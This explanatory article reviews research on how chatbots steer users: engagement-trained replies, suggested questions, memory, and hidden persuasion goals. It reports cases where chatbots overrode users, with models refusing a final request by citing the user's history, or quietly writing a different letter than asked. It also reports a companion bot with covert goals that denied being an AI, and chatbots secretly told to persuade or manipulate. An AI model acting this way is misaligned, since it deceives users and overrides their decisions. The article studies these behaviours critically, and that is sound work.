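| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
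|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back. Accepting a reply is a rough sign of satisfaction, and satisfaction seems to have mattered more for returning than conversation length did. The margins of error on the retention figures were about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is unlikely to be due to chance. A company that wants people to return next month therefore has less reason to prolong conversations than the word "engagement" suggests.

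Irvine and colleagues also tried predicting star ratings, which lengthened conversations by at most about 10%. In another test, predicting whether the user would continue the conversation lengthened conversations by as much as 51%. The star ratings may have contained too little information, since 84% of them were the top mark.

The companies behind the largest general assistants have published less about training of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides which model should answer in ChatGPT and is continuously trained on users' behaviour, including which responses they prefer and when they switch models. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained the wording of replies to keep people talking. Chai's results show that such training works on a companion app with a small and now very old model, but they don't show who else has used it.

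### Questions written for the user to tap

Many chatbots also show suggested questions as buttons. When the user taps one, it appears as the user's own message. Under the control rules, this counts as the user asking a question and taking control, even though the company's software wrote the words. There is more public evidence about training for engagement in suggested questions, because companies have published the objectives and the results of live tests.

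Baidu, the Chinese search company, trained a model to write questions that users of its search assistant would click. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) reports that in a seven-day live test, clicks on three tasks were on average 63%, 24% and 42% higher than with an earlier version of the model. Because the gains grew over the week, the paper infers that users' experience improved too. That doesn't follow, because people can click more often on questions whose answers disappoint them.

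ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has applied the idea to the moment before a conversation begins. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents*, report that about 20% of people who opened its chatbot left without writing anything. Their system looks through summaries of the person's past conversations and picks out interests the person is likely to return to. It then writes a short list of opening questions. Training favours lists with a high value of

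V = average predicted utility + λ × diversity

where utility combines the chance that the person will respond to a question with the number of conversations expected to follow, and λ sets how much variety counts. Zheng and colleagues say plainly that the aim is to maximise engagement.

This objective changes which topics the chatbot suggests. In one example, the user's history included planning a weekend, translating a Latin article and several conversations about anime. The system dropped the translation as noise and suggested anime conventions, a character to dress up as and three films for a relaxing weekend, along with one technical question. Across users, the suggestions shifted towards psychology, entertainment, and comics and games, which the paper describes as easier to engage with.

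Apart from the rise in clicks, the effects in the live test were small. The paper's abstract reports increases of 94.25% in clicks and 1.84% in the number of days people used the product, but its introduction gives the same figures per thousand, as the results table also appears to. If the figures are per thousand, clicks rose by 9.4%, days of use by 0.18% and the share of people who started a conversation by 0.13%. If 80% of people started one before, about 80.1% would have done so afterwards. With hundreds of millions of users, that is still many more conversations, but it does little to solve the problem the system was meant to address. The existing version already showed suggestions, so the test compared two kinds of suggestion, and a comparison with no suggestions might have shown a larger effect.

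Alibaba's researchers chose a different objective for a shopping assistant. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out that people may click on a suggestion that is misleading or that the assistant can't answer. They first trained their model on suggestions that users had clicked, then used another model to score new ones on whether the assistant could answer them, were factually sound, and added anything to the original request. They multiplied the three scores, so a suggestion that fails badly on one can't make up for it on the others.

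The new version increased a measure of chat activity by 6.81%, orders by 8.47% and the value of sales by 12.81% compared with an earlier version. So a company can increase engagement without training mainly for clicks, at least when users have come to shop. The choice was partly a matter of principle, but a newly launched assistant also has too few clicks to learn from. The quality score also rewards suggestions that add a brand, a budget or a product feature, all of which move the user closer to buying. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether customers were happy with what they bought.

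### Messages the chatbot sends first, and advertising

People see a suggested question only when they open the app, whereas an unprompted message can bring them back to it. Newser reports that AI characters on Instagram sent Shroff private messages such as "Hey bestie!" and "Miss me?". General assistants have started to make first contact too. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Pulse, which prepares a daily set of updates for the user, based partly on past conversations. A morning update on a subject the user is following may save them a search. It is harder to see what "Miss me?" does for a user besides prompting a reply, though some people who want company may welcome it.

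Advertising gives companies another reason to prolong conversations. If users pay a fixed monthly fee, each extra message uses computing power without bringing in more revenue, so the company mainly needs users to find the chatbot useful enough to renew. If advertisers pay, each extra answer is another place for an advert. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States and said they would not influence its answers. Keeping adverts separate from answers addresses the risk of biased advice, but not the incentive to prolong conversations. Anthropic said at about the same time that Claude would stay free of adverts, partly because advertising would give it an incentive to increase the time people spend with Claude.

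### What the companies say they want

Chai and ByteDance wrote in their papers that they were trying to increase engagement, but the motive for ChatGPT's closing offers is an inference. MediaCat states that the teasers were meant to increase engagement, and points out that most people use ChatGPT only lightly. That would give OpenAI a reason to want more engagement, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI intended the teasers to produce it. OpenAI acted to reduce the teasers after users complained, which is consistent with either an accident or an experiment that annoyed too many people.

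OpenAI said in August 2025 that it judged ChatGPT by whether people got what they came for, not by time spent or clicks, and that it also paid attention to whether they came back. In Chai's test, choosing replies that users accepted brought more people back but barely lengthened conversations, so a company can value return visits without wanting longer chats. Return visits don't prove that a chatbot is good for someone, though, because a person who has become dependent on it will also return.

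### When taking the lead helps

ByteDance says it uses opening questions because people often arrive with only a vague need and little idea of what the chatbot can do. A chatbot that waits for instructions is not much help to them. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested a chatbot that spoke first in this situation. Both give email addresses at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company whose posts they used.

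In one study, 28 people spent 15 minutes exploring a feed in which about 80% of the posts came from two or three categories, such as food and fashion. Half of them had a chatbot that described what was in the feed, offered directions to tap and asked at most one follow-up question. The other half had a chatbot that showed "How can I help you?" and waited. The first group looked at an average of 7.4 categories, and the second looked at 4.1. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the effort at 2.7 and the second at 4.5. The groups did not differ significantly in how much control they felt they had.

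Seven of the 14 people with the waiting chatbot did not open it in the first five minutes. Four of them later said they hadn't known what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon. When asked, 11 of the 14 said they would have preferred the chatbot to speak first, though some may have said yes out of politeness.

The experiment supports this kind of initiative, but it can't show that speaking first made the difference. The first group also got buttons, which save typing and show what is possible, and a system that gradually mixed new categories into the feed, which accounts for some of the extra variety. A fairer test would give both groups the same buttons and change only who starts. Seeing more categories also doesn't mean that people found something worth reading, although the first group reported more pleasant surprises.

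Clarifying questions are easier to justify, because the user has already said what they want and the chatbot only needs a missing fact. It makes sense to ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the bother of answering. Guessing the wrong length for a birthday poem wastes a few seconds, but a wrong guess about a child's weight could lead to a dangerous dose of medicine. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in a prompt that discourages Claude from interviewing people about minor details but requires it to ask for a child's age and weight if a user wants a dose and has given neither.

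Shaikh and colleagues found that chatbots rarely ask for clarification. In another study, the OpenAI models that offered further help most often did so in more than half of their answers. The two studies covered different models and conversations, so the comparison is rough. Still, chatbots seem to take the initiative more readily after answering, when a question mostly extends the conversation, than before, when it could prevent a mistake.

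## What do the chatbot and the user know about each other?

A chatbot that answers without asking first has to guess what the user needs. The more it knows about the user, the better it guesses, so companies have given their chatbots ways to keep information between conversations. Users know their own lives far better than any chatbot does, but they know much less about what shapes its answers. The table compares the two sides, using ChatGPT as the example.

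| Information | Who has it | What the other side can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | OpenAI and the model | Only what users have coaxed out of the model |
| Which model is answering | OpenAI | The user can ask |
| Past conversations and notes drawn from them | The chatbot | The user can reread old chats and see a partial summary of the notes |
| An estimate of whether the user is under 18 | OpenAI | The user can see the result and contest it |
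| Notes on earlier signs of danger | OpenAI | OpenAI has announced no way to read them |
| Broad knowledge of the subject | The chatbot | The user can ask, and check the answer elsewhere |
| The user's circumstances and aims | The user | Whatever the user mentions or the chatbot infers |

### Instructions, model changes and private notes

According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), most companies tell the model not to reveal its system prompt, which takes priority over what the user writes. Users can often add their own standing instructions, but these rank below the company's, so a company instruction the user can't see may override one the user wrote.

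A company can also rewrite its prompt at any time without retraining the model. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted a line that encouraged its chatbot Grok to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar line. Outsiders could follow these changes only because xAI publishes them. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, who overwhelmingly wanted more openness about system prompts, though saying so in a survey takes less effort than reading a prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage disclosure in particular settings.

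The model can change in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could pass a single message on a sensitive or emotional subject to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. But according to The Decoder, ChatGPT did not notify them of the switch, so they had to suspect one before they would think to ask. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides", which users could not turn off at the time.

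ChatGPT also estimates whether each user is under 18. OpenAI began rolling out this feature in January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). The estimate is based on the topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and their account history, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can correct the estimate by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. The settings show the estimated age group, but not which behaviour led to it.

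Users have less access to "safety summaries", which OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and separately from ordinary memory, and its announcement mentions no way for users to read them. Some secrecy is justified, because a person planning to hurt someone could otherwise delete the warning. But the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own tests, so some may contain errors that users can't correct because they can't read the notes.

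### How ChatGPT's memory works

A language model does not retain a conversation after it ends. For ChatGPT to remember something, the software around the model has to store it and supply it again as text. The software may add relevant details from past conversations to a new one, which OpenAI compares to how it uses custom instructions, the standing requests that users write in their settings.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three stages of ChatGPT's memory. From April 2024, ChatGPT added to a list of "saved memories" during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that". From April 2025, a background process also picked out useful details from old chats without being asked. Thurrott reported that the current version began rolling out in June 2026. It keeps a broader summary and revises it over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" later becomes "went to Singapore in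 July 2026".

Users can read this summary, correct it or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave things out, and so may the list of sources shown under some answers. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something doesn't delete it. If someone discusses a divorce and then deletes the chat, the divorce may remain in a saved memory. To remove it fully, they would have to delete the memory, the chat and any files that mention it, and disconnect any linked app that contains it, such as email. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. A temporary chat is simpler, because it adds nothing to memory and the user can start it without personalisation.

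### What the memories contain

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 InVivoGPT donors, 65 of whom had saved memories. They found an explicit request to remember something in only 4% of cases, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The 96% figure may be somewhat too high. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", and the examples they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

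About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details such as health information unless the user asked, yet ChatGPT's memories of 35% of participants included health information. GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human labellers 74% of the time, so these figures are approximate. It also found psychological content in 52% of memories, but this category is broad. Nearly three-quarters of those memories recorded a desire, which could be for anything from a career change to a cheaper dinner. One of the more revealing memories recorded that the user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

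On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. The paper describes this as 84% of memories being grounded in what users said, but the figure measures shared words, so a mistake copied from an old memory would count as grounded. The overlap with only the message that prompted the memory was 47%. GPT-4o's ratings are more informative, although they also took earlier memories into account. It rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to.

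One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored the weakly supported inference that the user liked Nirvana. The guess is probably right and does no harm if it is wrong. A mistake would be more serious if a user asked about a relative's illness and ChatGPT recorded the illness as the user's own.

Chatbots may also respond to traits that nobody has mentioned or stored. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that fairly simple programs could infer sensitive attributes from the wording of Reddit comments, and suggests that large language models may do it better. This finding doesn't show that chatbots act on such inferences. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a research tool that lets people upload their chat history and see what a model would infer from it, with each inference linked to the messages it is based on.

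### What the chatbot still has to guess

Users know their own situation better than the chatbot does. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for a flash on an underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT produced a general guide to compatible equipment. With a memory of the diver's camera, housing and lights, it named a particular part. In another example, an outdated memory led ChatGPT to suggest restaurants in Singapore to someone who had gone home to California.

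Facts like these are easy to correct once the user notices the mistake. Mistakes about the user's aims are harder to correct, because users may not have settled on an aim when they start typing and may change it halfway through. A record of what a user wanted last month is useful evidence of what they want now, but only the user can confirm it.

### Does it matter how much the chatbot knows?

*Tailored to you* tested how personalising a chatbot affects its users. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, analysed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, the second received a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and the third started afresh each day.

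People noticed the personalisation, but it made no detectable difference to how close they felt to the chatbot, how much they thought they had disclosed or whether they regretted it. It also didn't make them accept impossible suggestions more often in a test about new uses for a household object. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session across the groups. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, we can't tell how much of that rise came from the chatbot and how much from answering the same questions every day.

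Disclosures increased in every group, but the transcripts suggest that they increased faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, a difference that people did not report. That chatbot's users also accepted slightly more of the *plausible* suggestions in the household-object test. The researchers had not planned either comparison as a main test and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so both results need repeating.

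In the first session, people using either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice. The paper suggests that a chatbot may seem intrusive if it appears to know someone too soon. That can't explain the result for the memory version, which had nothing to remember yet. A footnote gives its instructions on how to personalise answers as a possible cause. For the questionnaire version, the gap shrank from 0.39 points to about 0.19 by the fifth session.

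By the end, people with the memory version or the unpersonalised one had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those with the questionnaire version showed no drop in comfort with asking friends and experts, even though their chatbot had the most information about them at the start. A speculative explanation in the paper is that drawing on a questionnaire made the chatbot seem more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend.

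The trial covered only information that people had given. The researchers told the chatbots not to speculate about users, so the results don't apply to guesses like those Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's memories.

### When the user changes direction

A chatbot that has adapted to someone may resist when that person changes their mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collected 118 public accounts of AI use, some of which describe this. In one, a user asked for a last image prompt, and the chatbot refused, listing the day's earlier "final" attempts and accusing the user of procrastinating. In another, a programmer was delighted when a chatbot held to an instruction, given at the start of the project, not to write complete code. Unlike the first user, the programmer had asked in advance to be overruled.

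To test this under controlled conditions, Yang had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the view they had built together, such as an offer to bring Alex back. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 each, GLM-5 in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four. Claude usually asked for an explanation instead of refusing outright. When five of the models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times.

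Models that complied with the executive's request still made unrequested changes in 71 of the 197 messages they delivered, often adding an apology. In a second scenario, a founder decided against taking a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses announced that decision. Forty-five did not provide the email, and 36 announced a pause or delay instead.

The models may have been holding to their view of the user, but this is less certain because they had also given advice during the ten rounds and may have been sticking to that. A better test would give a model notes about the user from conversations in which it had offered no advice. The executive also gave no reason for the reversal, and a good human assistant might well have asked for one.

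Yang then studied the effect on 360 people, using scripted replies. Participants invested in an imaginary startup and wrote a letter with a chatbot to attract other investors. After the main investor pulled out most of its money, participants chose to withdraw and asked the chatbot for a cancellation letter.

| How the chatbot responded | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation letter |
|---|---|---|
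| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Questioned the decision without citing it | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Chatbots that openly resisted stopped many people from acting, but nobody in those groups sent the wrong letter. When the chatbot substituted a different letter, 45 of 60 people sent it. Their ratings of how much the chatbot questioned their decision were about as low as those from people whose chatbot had obeyed.

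Not all 45 were misled. Thirty-four said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, and 43% of people with the obedient chatbot had also switched to that view by the end. The clearest evidence of harm is the other 11, who sent a suspension letter and then said they wanted to cancel. Participants could ask for changes but couldn't edit the letter themselves, which may have made mistakes more likely. Yang also notes that the history in these experiments came from a long conversation, so nobody has yet shown that memory stored between conversations has the same effect.

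### Why it is usually safe for a doctor to know more

People consult doctors because doctors know more about medicine, and a chatbot's broader knowledge is useful in the same way. Relying on it carries little risk when the user can check the result, as with a recipe or a train time, but more when the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Patients often can't judge their doctor's advice either, but in most countries the law and the profession protect them. Doctors must keep what they learn confidential, explain a treatment before the patient agrees to it, and put the patient's interests first. Patients can usually see their records, and a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise.

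Users of a general chatbot have weaker protections than these, or none. In the United States, a company that handles patient records for a hospital signs an agreement that binds it to health privacy rules. OpenAI signs such agreements with healthcare customers, but they don't cover ChatGPT's improved memory, and OpenAI tells those customers not to enter patient information when using it. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered details to improve its models unless the user opts out. A patient's file is also usually more complete than ChatGPT's summary, although Europeans can ask OpenAI for a copy of their data, as the InVivoGPT donors did.

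Medical notes are mostly used to treat the patient, whereas a chatbot can use a remembered detail in an unrelated task. In one account Yang collected, a chatbot cited a user's earlier remark about sleeping badly when it refused a technical request. Doctors may also refuse requests, but they may not quietly write a different prescription from the one they agreed with the patient, which is roughly what the chatbot that substituted the letter did.

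The comparison does not always favour doctors. They too can have a financial interest in another appointment, and they follow hospital policies that patients never read. A second opinion from another chatbot takes a minute, while one from another doctor may take months. Users can also open an unpersonalised temporary chat to get advice from a chatbot that knows nothing about them, but a family doctor can't forget a patient's history.

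## What happens when the chatbot has a goal the user cannot see?

Users may not know what goal a chatbot has, because a few lines in its system prompt can give it one that it never mentions. Yun and colleagues built a companion chatbot with hidden goals, had 22 adults talk to it for about a month in 2025, and then showed them the goals.

### A companion with a plan

Participants knew that the chatbot, called Day, was an AI that imitated a person, but not that it followed one of two strategies. Under the "vertical" strategy, Day stuck to a topic, asked probing questions and persisted if the user tried to deflect them. Under the "horizontal" strategy, it kept changing the subject to learn new things about the user. The researchers switched strategies on set dates, and 18 of the 22 participants encountered both.

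Two models ran Day. At the start of each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 30 to 40 seconds going through the person's entire chat history. It wrote a psychological profile, advice on how to talk to the person, a list of shared memories and a few goals for the session. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote Day's messages with this plan in its system prompt. One participant had told Day that she disliked coffee but drank it every day as a "liquid responsibility". Her plan told Day to explore what this ritual meant to her and connect it to her ambitions and anxieties. If Day asked about her coffee, she would probably have taken the question for small talk. Commercial assistants also keep notes about their users, but Day's notes included what to find out next.

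The study required 40 minutes of chatting, yet participants averaged 3.4 hours. Day's instructions may have contributed, since they included an example of how to get a friend who describes their day as "good" to say more.

### How users pushed back

Eleven participants felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda, mainly because of its questions. One felt dragged along without time to catch her breath. Another grew frustrated when horizontal Day changed the subject every five answers. When a third tried to end a topic, Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now".

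Some people changed the subject themselves or ended the session. One woman answered Day's questions with questions of her own, "so that he would work for me, not me for him". A man interviewed Day until it stopped interviewing him. Another chatted to it as a friend but switched to giving orders when he wanted more control. But Day's persistence suited some users. One said that when she was venting, ChatGPT just agreed with her and she continued to spiral. She said Day broke her train of thought by saying it was more curious about something else.

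Twelve of the 22 people acted on Day's suggestions. One went to a bookshop with his girlfriend, and others meditated for about five minutes and reported back. These cases show that people will do what a companion chatbot suggests, but not that its hidden goals influenced them. Those goals were about learning more about people, and neither strategy called for a trip to a bookshop. A better test of the goals' influence would compare how much people revealed about themselves under each strategy, which Yun and colleagues did not set out to do.

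### What users thought of the plan

In a 40-minute interview, participants reread their own chats, looked at extracts from other people's, and then saw Day's profile of them, its advice, its memories and its goals. The disclosure changed how all 22 understood their conversations, but in different ways. One woman now thought Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation", but also said that seeing its plan would help her organise her replies. A man liked the design but would have preferred not to know about it, because he would keep looking for "hooks". Another participant thought knowing about it didn't matter, because nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one.

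Eleven people became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had thought Day noticed a reluctance to go deeper, but under the horizontal strategy Day never went deeper with anyone. Twelve wanted controls, such as a way to tell Day to stop probing when they were tired. Sixteen still credited Day with responding to them.

Because reactions were mixed, Yun and colleagues propose "translucent design", or transparency on demand. Users could ask to see the chatbot's current strategy and the memories it was drawing on, and then change them. This would suit the man who preferred not to know, but it relies on users thinking to ask, and one participant had "no clue" that Day had goals. A short notice that a strategy exists, with details for anyone who wants them, might solve that problem. The study did not test either approach, since participants saw the whole plan at once,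 after their conversations.

### Three actors and four kinds of action

Yun and colleagues sort what participants described into a grid, according to who acted and how.

| Who acts | Intention (forming a goal) | Execution (acting on it) | Adaptation (adjusting) | Delimitation (setting limits) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Chooses a topic or tests the chatbot | Redirects or ends the chat | Changes style in response | Keeps some things private | A participant began using exclamation marks because Day did |
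| The chatbot | Pursues a topic | Affects what the user does | Matches the user's mood | Refuses a request | Day declined to take part in a detailed role-play |
| Both | Find a goal through a shared interest | Do something that needs both | Settle into a rhythm | Work out what is off limits | A participant asked Day to be more critical, and it began criticising him |

The grid helps separate ways of taking control that the word "lead" can lump together, such as choosing a topic and refusing one. But its categories overlap, and the researchers based them on the interviews, not the chats. The chatbot's row therefore shows what people thought Day was doing. Someone who praised Day for adapting may have been describing Day following a fixed instruction, so the grid is better evidence of who people thought was in control than of who led.

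The study has other limits. The participants had an average age of 24, and the researchers found them through acquaintances and acquaintances of acquaintances. Nobody used a version of Day without a strategy, so there was no baseline to compare the two strategies with.

Day's persona makes the results even harder to interpret. Under both strategies, its instructions said that it had a body, could feel pain and must never admit to being an AI. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. Its instructions also said to announce when it was bored and to drop boring topics, which could lead it to change the subject even under the vertical strategy. People who felt that Day was pushy or had a mind of its own may have been reacting to this persona rather than to the hidden strategy.

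### Can a hidden goal change people's opinions?

Day's goals concerned what to talk about, but a company could also give a chatbot an opinion to promote. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this works. They built a general assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, then used it for another eight weeks in one of three groups.

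For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It had to wait for a natural opening, keep to a sentence or two and raise the subject at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

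| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a five-point scale of opinion | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| The same shift in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Margin of error on that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

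The covert chatbot's effect on support for basic income could therefore be zero. One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to raise the subject. It did so in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had come across it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned.

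The argument also had little effect on people who did receive it. Velez and colleagues estimate that it shifted their views by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views didn't shift any further. A passing remark may be much less persuasive than a full argument. The typical covert conversation contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

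The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people gave their opinion immediately after the open conversation but possibly weeks after the last covert remark. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure but still well below 0.36. The covert effect was so small that Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up survey, so we don't know how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

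People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they trusted it about as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would face a trade-off, because subtle persuasion does little and more forceful persuasion drives users away. The participants may have been unusually alert, since the consent form warned them they might see persuasive information.

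*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI changed more minds than champion debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points to a lack of evidence that AI is persuading people in ordinary use. The results above help explain this gap, because a chatbot's skill at arguing makes little difference if most people seldom discuss politics with it.

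### Hidden goals in personal matters

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner has already raised the subject, so a chatbot with a hidden preference would not have to wait for an opening or fit its argument into a conversation about something else. The one-point result therefore provides little evidence about this situation.

A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is more relevant. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect in the main experiment. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101.

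Hidden goals can have a much larger effect when people want a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the titles to promote.

| How people chose | Share choosing a promoted book |
|---|---|
| Search page with promoted books near the top | 22.4% |
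| Chatbot that listed promoted books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive, as Velez and colleagues' argument would predict, but its share was still almost double the search page's. Only 14.6% of people using that version noticed any bias. The labels made no significant difference, so telling people about a goal may not be enough to protect them from it. The stakes were low, though, and most participants gave up their book when the researchers offered them a dollar for it.

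In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people about either purchases or emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each emotional scenario had one helpful response and three harmful ones, such as blaming oneself. People who discussed these scenarios with a chatbot that had a hidden harmful aim switched to a harmful response in 42.3% of cases, compared with 12.8% for those who used a neutral chatbot. About 86% found the chatbot with the hidden aim helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral one. Adding psychological tactics did not make the chatbot with the hidden aim more effective.

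These results are worrying, but the dilemmas were imaginary and each group had only about 40 people. Participants knew only what the researchers told them about the people in the story, whereas someone asking about their own marriage can compare the advice with years of experience and may care more about making the right decision.

People may still argue less with a chatbot than they would with another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI challenged participants' everyday opinions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade an AI.

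A chatbot can also pursue some goals without changing anyone's mind. Every message gave Day another chance to learn about the user. If a company wanted longer conversations or more personal data, every message would give its chatbot another chance to get them. Velez and colleagues measured opinions about a policy, so their experiment can't show how well a chatbot would achieve either goal.

### Steering, persuasion and manipulation

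Steering is about where the conversation goes next, and persuasion is about what the person believes or does. Day steered when it asked a follow-up question, even if it didn't favor a particular answer. A chatbot that makes a strong case when a user asks for its opinion is persuading without steering, because the user chose the subject.

Manipulation is harder to define. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, count any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour as persuasion, and treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. This disagreement is mostly about words. What makes an influence manipulative matters more, and there are at least three possible criteria: it is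 hidden, it bypasses the person's reasoning, or it harms them.

Sabour and colleagues define manipulation as covertly influencing people in pursuit of a hidden objective, often by exploiting their biases and emotions. Secrecy alone seems both too broad and too narrow as a test. A teacher who guides a pupil towards an answer without saying so has a hidden aim, but few people would call that manipulation. A companion chatbot that begs a user not to leave is open about its aim but may still be manipulating them.

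Akbulut and colleagues focus on reasoning instead. They think a manipulator deliberately gets around or weakens someone's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. Pleading can be manipulative on this view, since they count appeals to guilt and fear among the warning signs. It is less clear whether a chatbot is manipulative if it hides its aim but offers only true and relevant reasons, which is roughly what Velez and colleagues' chatbot was supposed to do. This wouldn't count as rational persuasion, which Akbulut and colleagues say must have transparent goals, but it doesn't obviously get around anyone's reasoning either. One could reply that the aim is itself relevant information. For example, a shopper who doesn't know that a bookseller earns a commission has no reason to give the bookseller's recommendation less weight.

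According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails or does no harm, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves.

Their experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, suggest that a chatbot's use of manipulative tactics should be measured separately from its effect on people. The researchers gave a Google model a hidden goal and told it either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second, but the two were about equally likely to change people's minds. Both did better than a set of one-sided information cards. On health supplements, only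 the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, so a chatbot's success on one subject is a poor guide to its success on another.

It is also unclear whether manipulation requires someone to intend it. Researchers wrote Day's strategies deliberately, but a chatbot might learn to make users feel guilty because training rewarded replies that kept them talking. The effect on the user could be the same, but this case is hard to classify because Akbulut and colleagues' definition includes the word "deliberately".

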